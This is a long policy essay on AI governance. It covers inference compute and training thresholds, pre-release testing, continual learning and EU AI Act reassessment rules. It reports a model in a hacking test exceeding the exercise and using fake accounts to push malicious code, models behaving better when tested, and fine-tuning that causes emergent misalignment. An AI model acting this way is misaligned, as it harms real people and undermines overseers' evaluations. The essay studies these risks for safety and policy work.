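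Suppose first that training stays at about its present scale while each answer takes a hundred times as much computation. When a company finished training a new model and used the same chips to serve customers, it could handle only 1% as many tasks as before, so the model would affect the economy more slowly. The first systems to match a human worker might cost more than the worker, which would give safety researchers and governments time to examine them. Customers who paid more would get better answers, and OpenAI already charged ten times as much for the version that reasoned longest. Smaller companies might find it easier to compete, because a larger share of the cost would come from serving customers rather than up front. Stolen or openly published weights would be worth somewhat less to anyone who could not afford to run them at scale. But someone who wanted only a few answers, such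 as how to make a biological weapon, could afford to spend heavily on each.

For compute thresholds, the argument depends on an exchange rate. Ten times the inference compute improves results about as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute. The Forethought essay turns this into a rule of thumb, counting in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

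The table applies the rule to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European limit.

| Inference compute per answer | Equivalent increase in training compute | The model performs like one trained with |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5 times | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 100 times | 25 times | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 1,000 times | 130 times | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 10,000 times | 630 times | 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

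A hundredfold increase effectively puts the model past the European threshold, and a thousandfold increase puts it past the Californian one, although its training compute hasn't changed. Ord's own example is the last row, rounded up to 10^27. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, so an increase of that size is plausible. Ord also warns that many techniques reach a plateau, where more computation doesn't help until researchers find a better method.

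The plateau is the main point of the reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team wants an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If extra inference could raise a permitted model to the level of one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the ban would have a large loophole. Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow in the team's programme who wrote the reply in a personal capacity, collected public test results for models of many sizes. In every half-year period, scores rose as models generated more text, then flattened. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given inference budget.

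Ruiloba Portilla estimates that smaller models needed about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to match the score of models with ten times the training compute on a set of difficult science questions. That makes each order of magnitude of inference worth 0.71 orders of magnitude of training, which is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate. (The two amounts of text given in support, 1.6 million fragments and 111,300, differ by only 1.2 orders of magnitude, which would favour Ord slightly more.) The two therefore agree on how much inference is needed to replace training, but they differ on how far down the table a real model can go.

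The evidence for an early plateau is suggestive but thin. Most of the curves compare different models at different budgets, so they may partly reflect differences in how much text the models produce. They also leave out repeated sampling and filtering, one of the main ways to use inference compute, and the tests are weighted towards science and mathematics. A cleaner comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, the larger trained with nine times as much compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in inference compute, but on a test of agents using tools, the smaller one gained more. In general, the larger model had the advantage on harder tests. This is mildly reassuring, because the tasks that worry regulators most tend to be hard and long.

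Even if the gains from extra inference level off, a legislature would have to lower its training-compute threshold to account for them. If the gains stopped at a hundredfold increase in inference, a model could still perform like one trained with 25 times as much compute, so the threshold would have to be 25 times lower to catch the same abilities. The plateau would limit the size of this adjustment, but Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models can generally use more inference before their scores flatten, so the adjustment would need regular revision.

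*The Inference Gap*, a conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, points to DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of o1, one of the best models at the time. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. DeepSeek released it in January 2025, about seven months before the EU's duties for the most capable models began to apply. Efficient training contributed to R1's performance along with inference, but in either case a regulator relying only on the threshold would have missed the model.

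Ord nevertheless softened his conclusion. In February he wrote that the change would "derail" governance by compute thresholds, but in October he wrote only that it might "potentially undermine" such measures. He kept the example of a 10^24 model performing like a 10^27 one, but added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models trained with a great deal of compute can also benefit from longer reasoning, and the most capable models will probably still be among them. This supports using thresholds to find the leading developers, but hardly to catch every dangerous model.

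### More computation inside training

Developers can also use a slow reasoning model to train a faster one. Most simply, they can have the reasoning model produce many proofs or programs, then check them and add the best to the training data. Ord thinks the main effect would be to let pretraining grow again after developers had run short of good text. Repeating the process, a method called iterated distillation and amplification, could have larger effects.

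DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 how the loop works. It began with an untrained network that evaluated positions without looking ahead. A search procedure used the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead, which made the program's play much stronger. After the program had played 25,000 games against itself, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The network could then find some of those moves without a search. Searching with the improved network produced even stronger play, and the cycle began again. Within 72 hours, the program won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 with search, compared with the low 3,000s for the best humans. Without search, its rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional.

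If the same loop worked for language models, a company could repeatedly turn abilities that require long reasoning into ones that need little computation, perhaps improving its models much faster than by building larger ones. Ord calls this arguably a form of recursive self-improvement. If it succeeds, Ord expects general AI to arrive sooner and outsiders to know less about it, because a company could keep its strongest models internal while it improved them. Governments might not notice an acceleration until a far more capable model went on sale. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

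Go has clear rules and a definite winner, unlike most of what people ask language models to do. In October 2025 Ord added that no laboratory was yet known to have made the loop work for language models, which he saw as a reason for caution. xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, without a clear jump in performance.

Ruiloba Portilla nevertheless finds this half of Ord's argument harder to dismiss. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more text than would be best if training were the only cost, because this makes each answer cheaper. The typical cost of reaching a given score on one broad index of tests fell about 73-fold a year, though that estimate is shaky, since other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. Cheap answers make it affordable to generate training data in bulk, but public data can't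 show whether a company is running the loop.

### Gains from tools and restricted assets

Letting a model reason longer is one of several ways to improve its results without changing its weights. Goemans and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, group these "non-model gains" into three categories.

Inference gains come from using more computation for each answer. Qwen3-4B, a model with only four billion weights, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used a new method for combining many attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating roughly twice as much text, although Gemini 3 is generally the better model.

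Systems gains come from the software around the model, such as tools, elaborate instructions and teams of cooperating agents. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw in real software. The stored transcripts that helped Qwen3.5-9B in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues would also count as a systems gain. Once somebody publishes a good design, others can copy it for free. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

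Asset gains come from things the developer and its testers don't have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's knowledge of weapons. The evidence is weakest for these gains, almost by definition. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier research in which specialised data sets improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. That research shows how much the right data can help, but it doesn't measure what secret data would add.

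One objection is that the base model still matters most. Big Sleep and most other impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and software can't make a weak model brilliant. Goemans and colleagues largely accept this and want to keep rules for models. But they argue that the minimum ability available to everyone keeps rising, so more people can reach a dangerous result even if the best results still require the best model. This is convincing for dangers whose difficulty is fixed, such as finding flaws in old software. The base model may well remain decisive, however, when an attacker has to outdo defenders who also have the latest models.

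### What the law counts

None of the compute thresholds in force counts inference, the computation used to answer customers' questions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the European Act, Biden's revoked executive order and the UK's voluntary code do not address it. California's definition doesn't list it either.

Inference inside training is different, because under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 developers count all computation that contributes directly to changing the weights. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists the generation of synthetic data as part of this computation. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an earlier outside study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agreed that reasoning or search built into the training process should count, but leaned against counting the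 generation of synthetic data, which they thought was closer to assembling a data set. A developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, then use it again for a different model, and it is unclear how much of the computation to attribute to each model.

The European count can therefore capture much of Ord's second branch, though perhaps too late. Ord reads the Act as requiring oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. Ansari cites a legal analysis concluding that the Act also covers systems used internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out how the Act's duties would apply to inference.

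The Act has two other ways to deal with the first branch, neither of which depends on adding inference compute to the total. The Commission can designate a model because of its capabilities, and under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers should consider inference compute when they assess risk.

### Proposals to regulate inference

The Forethought essay identifies a problem with simply adding inference to the threshold. A training threshold picks out dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on how someone uses a model. The same weights might count as harmless in one use and as a frontier model in another, if a customer requests a very long answer. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to reason at length. That would be workable but more complicated, and by now it would cover a great many models.

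Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can select for one call, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep the model's written reasoning for auditors in high-risk uses. Testing at the declared budget is the most useful of these ideas because it repairs an existing test without a new legal category. But an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task, so a limit per call is a poor measure of the total. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also ignore the declared budget.

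Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose accounts of how a whole company uses its computing. The company would log every workload under headings such as research, internal inference and service to customers, and note whether the output feeds back into training. It would publish the share of computing under each heading, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The accounts are meant to verify a slowdown in AI research, but they would also reveal the loop that Ord worries about if the company labelled its work honestly.

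The broadest assessment so far is Ansari's feasibility study of September 2026, which rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. The large providers already sell or use the technology behind 15 of them. They count the text each customer generates, limit the rate of requests, record which account sent each request and can suspend accounts. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but can't govern what happens after training.

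A "deployable" mechanism is not necessarily adequate against every user. Thirteen of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against an unskilled user, but only three against a user with a state's resources, and none against a state that runs the model on its own machines. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into the model itself. The ratings are mostly one person's judgment, though a second rater checked seven and agreed on five. They cover commercial services, so they don't apply to a model running on someone's laptop.

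Privacy is another obstacle, because a record of inference may contain millions of private questions, while a record of a training run concerns one company's project. Ansari compares monitoring inference to the surveillance of communications. Rules that target unusually heavy inference would also become outdated as methods improve, just as training thresholds do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari's companion paper, notes that monitors can currently tell training from inference by their patterns of computation, but that these patterns may grow more alike.

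### A modest change as a test

Reasoning models were a relatively mild technical change. They came from the same companies, ran on the same chips and kept their weights fixed after release. Even so, they weakened the link between training compute and ability within months of the European Act's entry into force. The European system could respond through the power to designate models and through the code of practice, which appeared ten months after o1, but the training-compute threshold did not change. California's legislators had a year to study the new models, yet their law counts only training compute.

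The repair was fairly easy because the weights were fixed. Testers who had underestimated a model could rerun the same checkpoint with a larger budget and see what they had missed. This doesn't work for a model that learns from its users, because the experience that will change it comes after testing.

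## Testing a fixed model before release

A government institute that tests a new AI model usually works on a fixed checkpoint. Oxford AIGI reduces the procedure to four steps. The institute receives the model, runs its tests and writes a report on the model's abilities and risks, and the developer then releases that same model or holds it back. (Oxford AIGI adds that, in reality, developers care little about the report and institutes avoid upsetting them.)

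In a test for help with biological weapons, experts ask the model increasingly sophisticated questions and measure how much dangerous information they get. Tests of hacking ability give the model a task to carry out. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, and switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos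 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Testers switch off a model's safeguards to learn what it can do for someone who gets past them. For much the same reason, they test fine-tuned versions and versions from before safety training.

The number of runs matters as well as the choice of task. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, so an institute that ran the exercise only five times would have a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Rarer failures are harder to rule out. If 1,000 independent test questions produce no harmful answer, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, but only for questions like those in the test. At a million such questions a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 harmful answers.

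### From the tested copy to the user

To get from "this copy passed" to "what users get is safe", a regulator first has to assume that the tests would have brought out any dangerous behaviour. That is a difficulty with every model. The inference also needs three premises that come from freezing the model:

- users receive the same weights that the institute tested;
- the model behaves the same way toward every user;
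- it carries nothing over from one session to the next.

Pacchiardi and colleagues use *z* for everything a system carries over from its past. In their notation, the institute tests the starting state, *z*₀. Its findings apply to all users as long as *z* still equals *z*₀ whenever anyone asks a question. Chatbots with a memory feature already break the third premise, even though their weights have not changed since testing.

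Safeguards that operate after release depend on these premises too. Developers use the released checkpoint to set up both their filters and the monitors that read the model's written reasoning. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that if the model learns after release, a monitor may flag inputs that the model now handles correctly and miss new kinds of failure.

### What METR could conclude about fixed models

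Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the catastrophic risks from the company's own models and shows how far the inference goes when the weights don't change. It argues that the models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment (aims or tendencies that the developer did not intend) running through all their behaviour. Direct assessment of the models is one of four grounds for this. The others are experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how the models were trained. Anthropic rates misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each ground alone, so the stronger conclusion depends on the grounds being fairly independent. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's overall rating for this kind of risk rose from "very low" to "low".

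METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its review in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited abilities, and they gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

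METR's reason for agreeing is a problem for any system that keeps learning, because continual learning is meant to make models more able. A model that is safe because it is well behaved might stay safe as it becomes more able, but one that is safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe can't be assumed safe once it becomes strong enough to cause one.

A second METR review, for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, covered the risk that AI takes over research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepts that the risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's best task-based tests of the ability to automate R&D had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to measure further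 gains.

In its May review of Anthropic's previous report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Months of uneventful use are weaker evidence about a model that keeps learning than about a frozen one, because much of that evidence is about versions earlier than the one on sale.

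Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation. After the capture-the-flag incident, Anthropic and the UK institute found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test. Similarly, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when a company reports good scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the model to game them.

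### How learning after release breaks the premises

Oxford AIGI's imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, passes its tests. It refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known security flaws. Its weights then change over six months as it learns from its users.

Some users are security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns from them and becomes better at exploiting flaws, although nobody intended it to. Its weights have changed since the institute tested it, and the institute's estimate of its hacking ability is now too low.

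CodeBot's refusals can also weaken without anyone intending it. When it declines a request, some users reply that they are professionals testing their own systems, and most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that giving in after an objection usually satisfies the user. It can't easily identify the few users who are lying, so it becomes more likely to help them too. The same weights encode CodeBot's abilities and its safety training, and Oxford AIGI stresses that nothing protects the safety training from changes to the abilities.

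Finally, CodeBot may come to associate formal wording and systematic probing with tests, and respond to them more cautiously. A retest would then measure its behavior in tests rather than in ordinary use. All three cases are thought experiments, and Oxford AIGI does not measure how quickly these changes would happen.

If each customer's copy learns separately, the second premise fails too, and one report can't describe them all. Because the third premise no longer holds, an attacker can spread an attack over many sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues give the example of a series of harmless-looking chemistry lessons, each of which slightly changes what the system refuses to do. They also describe how a medical system that learns from empathetic conversations might become worse at reasoning about patient privacy.

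Some dangerous changes wouldn't appear in a test of abilities or tendencies. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat facts and permissions as separate from a system's general profile. A copy that has memorised the password to a customer's database can do more harm than an otherwise identical copy, though both might get the same scores.

### Measurements from fine-tuning

Deliberate fine-tuning is the nearest measured equivalent to learning from use. Chan's talk quotes its best-known safety finding, that harmless and commonly used training data can weaken a model's safety training. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave chat models 330 harmful requests before and after training them further on ordinary instruction-following data. The share of requests that received fully harmful answers rose from about 5% to more than 30%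 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from below 1% to about 16% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Chan also cites a later example, in which the researcher Jack Morris trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b on a small collection of web text. The model reverted to something like a "base" model, one that has had no post-training and only continues text.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. They then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared in a control version where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class,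 even though the assistant wrote the same code. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant's intentions, and a test limited to coding would probably have missed it.

Such transfer can also be harmless. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "nerdy" conversational style.

These studies show that the changes in Oxford AIGI's scenarios can happen, but not how fast they would happen in a product, because the training data was far more uniform than the requests of a million users, and a company could mix safety examples into every update. On the other hand, the researchers trained the models only briefly, while a continually learning product would keep training.

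### An agent that stayed changed after a reset

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) measured drift in an agent with memory and fixed weights. The agent, built on GPT-4.1 mini, had a written self-description with instructions to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that favoured short, decisive answers with few caveats. The agent then went through practice conversations in which users rewarded speed and confidence, and it could store what it learned. Finally, Tallam restored the original self-description but kept the memory. In each condition, the agent answered five questions with no clear right answer, such as whether to roll out a security patch on incomplete data. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers.

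| Condition | Short, decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The reset left about two-thirds of the change in place, since (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68. Anyone who checked only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

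Five tasks and one family of models are a very small basis for a general conclusion. Also, the memory recorded users who liked quick, confident answers, so the agent may have been using it as intended, to give its users what they had asked for.

A follow-up pilot used ten tasks, two models from different companies and a memory of 50 general technical questions and answers unrelated to the tasks. Tallam measured how far each answer's meaning was from that of the answer given under the original conditions. After the reset, GPT-4o mini's answers were still 0.149 away, down from 0.196, and Claude Haiku 4.5's were 0.145 away, down from 0.184. But adding any text to a model's context can change its answers, and no condition both restored the description and cleared the memory. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate a lasting habit from this general effect.

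Deleting the memory would have undone every change, since the model would then have received the same input as at the start. The reset in the experiment was incomplete, so the result gives no reason to think that drift in stored memory is permanent. To undo changes to the weights, an operator would need a saved checkpoint.

### Sampling many possible histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to repeat all tests after every update for general-purpose systems that change often and separately for each user. They propose testing the course of a system's learning instead, in two stages.

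Before release, evaluators build a sandbox, an artificial environment in which many copies of the system can learn from long series of interactions. Evaluators script some of these interactions, including attacks. In others, simulated users react to what the system does, or the system chooses its own next task. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause the learning and run ordinary tests of abilities and tendencies on each copy. For CodeBot, they might simulate 200 customers over six months and test every copy once a month, for a total of 1,200 rounds of testing. The results would show how often normal use leads to dangerous abilities or tendencies, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce them.

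The sandbox also produces training data for the second stage. Each record contains the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed and the test results afterwards. Evaluators use these records to train a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts how a released copy will behave after its next interactions. The monitor should report the uncertainty of its forecast and give a warning when a copy becomes hard to predict or seems to be under attack. The forecast matters more than the survey of possible histories when defending against attackers, but less when dealing with ordinary drift.

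So far this is mainly a proposal. The nearest working example Pacchiardi and colleagues cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within a single context.

### Chaos and hidden end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues devote much of their paper to two reasons why the plan might fail. The first is chaos. A forecast is useful only if similar copies with similar experiences develop in similar ways. In a chaotic system, a small initial difference *δ* grows roughly as *δe*^(*λt*), where *λ* is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If *Δ* is the largest acceptable error, the forecast holds until about

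*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*).

Better measurement helps little because the length of the forecast grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. With *λ* = 0.1 per session, measuring the copy's state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 23 sessions. Weather forecasts have the same problem, even though meteorologists know the governing equations well.

The second obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states toward which its learning tends to settle. Testing histories that start near one attractor may provide no information about the others. Suppose one customer history in 10,000 leads to a dangerous attractor. A sandbox test with 200 histories would miss it 98% of the time, yet among a million customers, about 100 copies of the system would end up there. An attacker who knew which histories lead there could steer many more copies to it.

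One pair of diverging copies is enough to demonstrate chaos, and one bad history is enough to reveal a new attractor, but no finite number of good histories can rule out either problem.

Developers could design systems that are easier to forecast. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest limiting how much experience a system accumulates before someone checks it, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. They also suggest "contractive" updates, which make two copies that receive the same input more alike. If each update reduces the difference between them to 90% of what it was, about a tenth remains after 22 updates. That would suppress chaos, but the effect of any early lesson would fade at the same rate, and customers pay for a learning system so that it remembers. Pacchiardi and colleagues admit that all of this would be voluntary, and they leave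 the connection with regulation to later work.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. They reply that nobody can know this before trying, and that the trials should begin with today's memory-based systems. Another is that output filters are enough. Filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but they may miss a new ability or detect it too late. A third is that testers already fine-tune models and attack them to see what they might become. They accept that the aim is the same, but say that current tests don't account for what each released copy will experience.

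Another objection is that researchers in traditional online learning simply test the system after each step. This works when the system learns a known list of tasks, but not when there are a million copies of it and no list of what they will learn.

The argument for starting early is persuasive because sandboxes for systems with memory do not need a new kind of model. But a regulator could not yet rely on a forecast, because nobody has shown that simulated customers resemble real ones closely enough.

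### Drift limits, logs and internal checks

Oxford AIGI suggests several more direct safeguards, but judged in January 2026 that none was fully developed. Parts of some are usable.

A drift limit would require a new evaluation whenever a released system moved more than a set distance from its tested state. Companies can already compare a new checkpoint with an old one on a fixed set of questions. Choosing the distance is the hard part, because an average over all questions can hide the change that matters. If a system stops refusing one kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the test set, its overall refusal rate moves by at most 0.1 percentage points. A useful limit would therefore need separate thresholds for the most dangerous abilities. Chan adds that a system tested repeatedly on the same questions may adapt to them, especially if the tests feed back into its learning.

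Update logs would record what a system learned and when. Software for tracking changes to files can do this today for written instructions and memories, but a list of changed weights tells a reader almost nothing. Tallam expresses the difference as a score for how hard each part of an agent is to govern:

*g* = *μc*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + *ε*),

where *μ* is how often the part changes, *c* how strongly it affects the rest, *r* how easily someone can reverse a change and *o* how well people can observe it. The small number *ε* prevents division by zero. With Tallam's illustrative values, a self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and weights 0.90. The inputs are guesses, but the ranking is sensible. The self-description changes most often and is the easiest to supervise, because anyone can read it and change it back.

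*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company searched transcripts of its own tests for hacking incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further case of similar severity. Reviewing records on this scale is therefore feasible, but the first search missed an incident because nobody knew which records mattered.

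Separating a model's stable parts from its learning parts is the safeguard that uses the most familiar technology. Adapters already store new learning separately from the frozen original weights. But the model's answer depends on both, so an adapter can still override a refusal that the frozen weights would have produced. Oxford AIGI has in mind a design that puts the safety behaviour in a part that learning can't override, and nobody has yet shown how to build one.

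The last idea is to look inside the model and identify which internal features produce a behaviour. Oxford AIGI argues that if interpretability researchers knew, say, the 50 features behind refusal, a program could check them after each batch of updates, with fewer resources than any behavioural test and perhaps before the behaviour changed. But current methods describe a model at one moment, and no mature method can follow a feature through a million updates. Even if all 50 features were intact, the model might have learned a way around them.

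Chan proposed using an existing method, metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change, so a tester doesn't need an up-to-date list of correct answers. A tester could ask CodeBot for the same malware in two programming languages and expect CodeBot to refuse both times. Chan knew of no application of the method to continual learning and doubted that it would be enough.

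### Releasing what a model has learned in batches

The best argument that pre-release testing will survive is that a company doesn't have to release each lesson as soon as the model learns it. It can collect a week's experience, train a candidate copy, test that copy and replace the old one only if it passes. Cursor does this with Composer every few hours. Between releases, the three premises hold again for the weights. If something goes wrong on the company's servers, staff can retest the current copy or load an earlier checkpoint.

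Companies are likely to prefer this arrangement anyway, since a product that changes unpredictably is a commercial risk. A full evaluation takes too long to run for every batch, but a company could run a short set of tests each time and a full evaluation every few months, or sooner if the model exceeds a drift limit. Outside evaluators could also test on a schedule. In a progress report of June 2026, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. In October, Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), which would make such repeated checks easier.

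Testers who check updates in batches can still miss gradual drift if they compare each batch only with the one before. Suppose a company accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, because a difference that small could be chance. After a hundred updates, about three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the rate could have risen by almost 20 points without any update failing the test. To catch this, the company has to compare every candidate with the last version that went through a full evaluation.

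Batching also works best when all customers share one model. If a million customers each have a copy that learns separately, the company can delay their updates but can't examine each copy closely, so it must again rely on sampling and forecasting. Restoring an old checkpoint doesn't remove what the faulty version wrote into customers' memory files, so a rollback has to cover those files too. Once a copy runs on a customer's own computer, its maker can't retest it or roll it back unless the customer cooperates.

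## When a changed system must be assessed again

Most updates to an AI system don't need a full new evaluation, so someone has to decide which changes are large enough to need one. Under European product law, that decision depends on what the maker foresaw at the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to a medical device in advance. AI companies have written their own triggers for a new evaluation, based at first on multiples of computing power and later mostly on judgment.

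### Substantial modification in the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules for finished products apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or a safety component in a machine. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if it stays with its current customer.

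CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains how Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification". CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system passed its assessment.

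CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is a harder case, because the purpose and the kind of data stay the same but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. The department could also lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings, which changes who gets an interview without altering the code or the training data. Whether each change counts as a substantial modification depends largely on what the first assessment covered.

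Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, this covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. Providers cannot know a system's future weights in advance, so the exception is only useful if they can pre-determine a range of changes. CERRE reads it this way, treating learning from users as exempt as long as the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment.

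*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed those limits must be. A provider of recruitment software might promise only that overall accuracy will stay above 80%, or it might set separate limits for men, women and each age group. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. Providers have a reason to choose broad limits, because a broad enough plan would cover almost any update. For most high-risk uses outside product-safety law, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to accept the limits before the system goes on sale.

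A repeat assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. The Commission's general guide to product rules, from which the AI Act takes the concept, lets a manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification didn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new motor but is much less helpful for a model with new weights, because the same weights produce every answer, so it is hard to show that any aspect is unaffected.

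Another of CERRE's examples is a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's surgical risk. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm levels on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the estimates become more accurate. But the ward system's vendor had validated its alarms against the old estimates, so they may now miss patients who are getting worse. The combination has become more dangerous even though nobody has substantially modified any single system.

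None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In June the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Nannini, Smith and colleagues conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Because their conclusion concerns untraceable drift, a provider that logs each update and compares the results with a fixed baseline would have a much better case for compliance.

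### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

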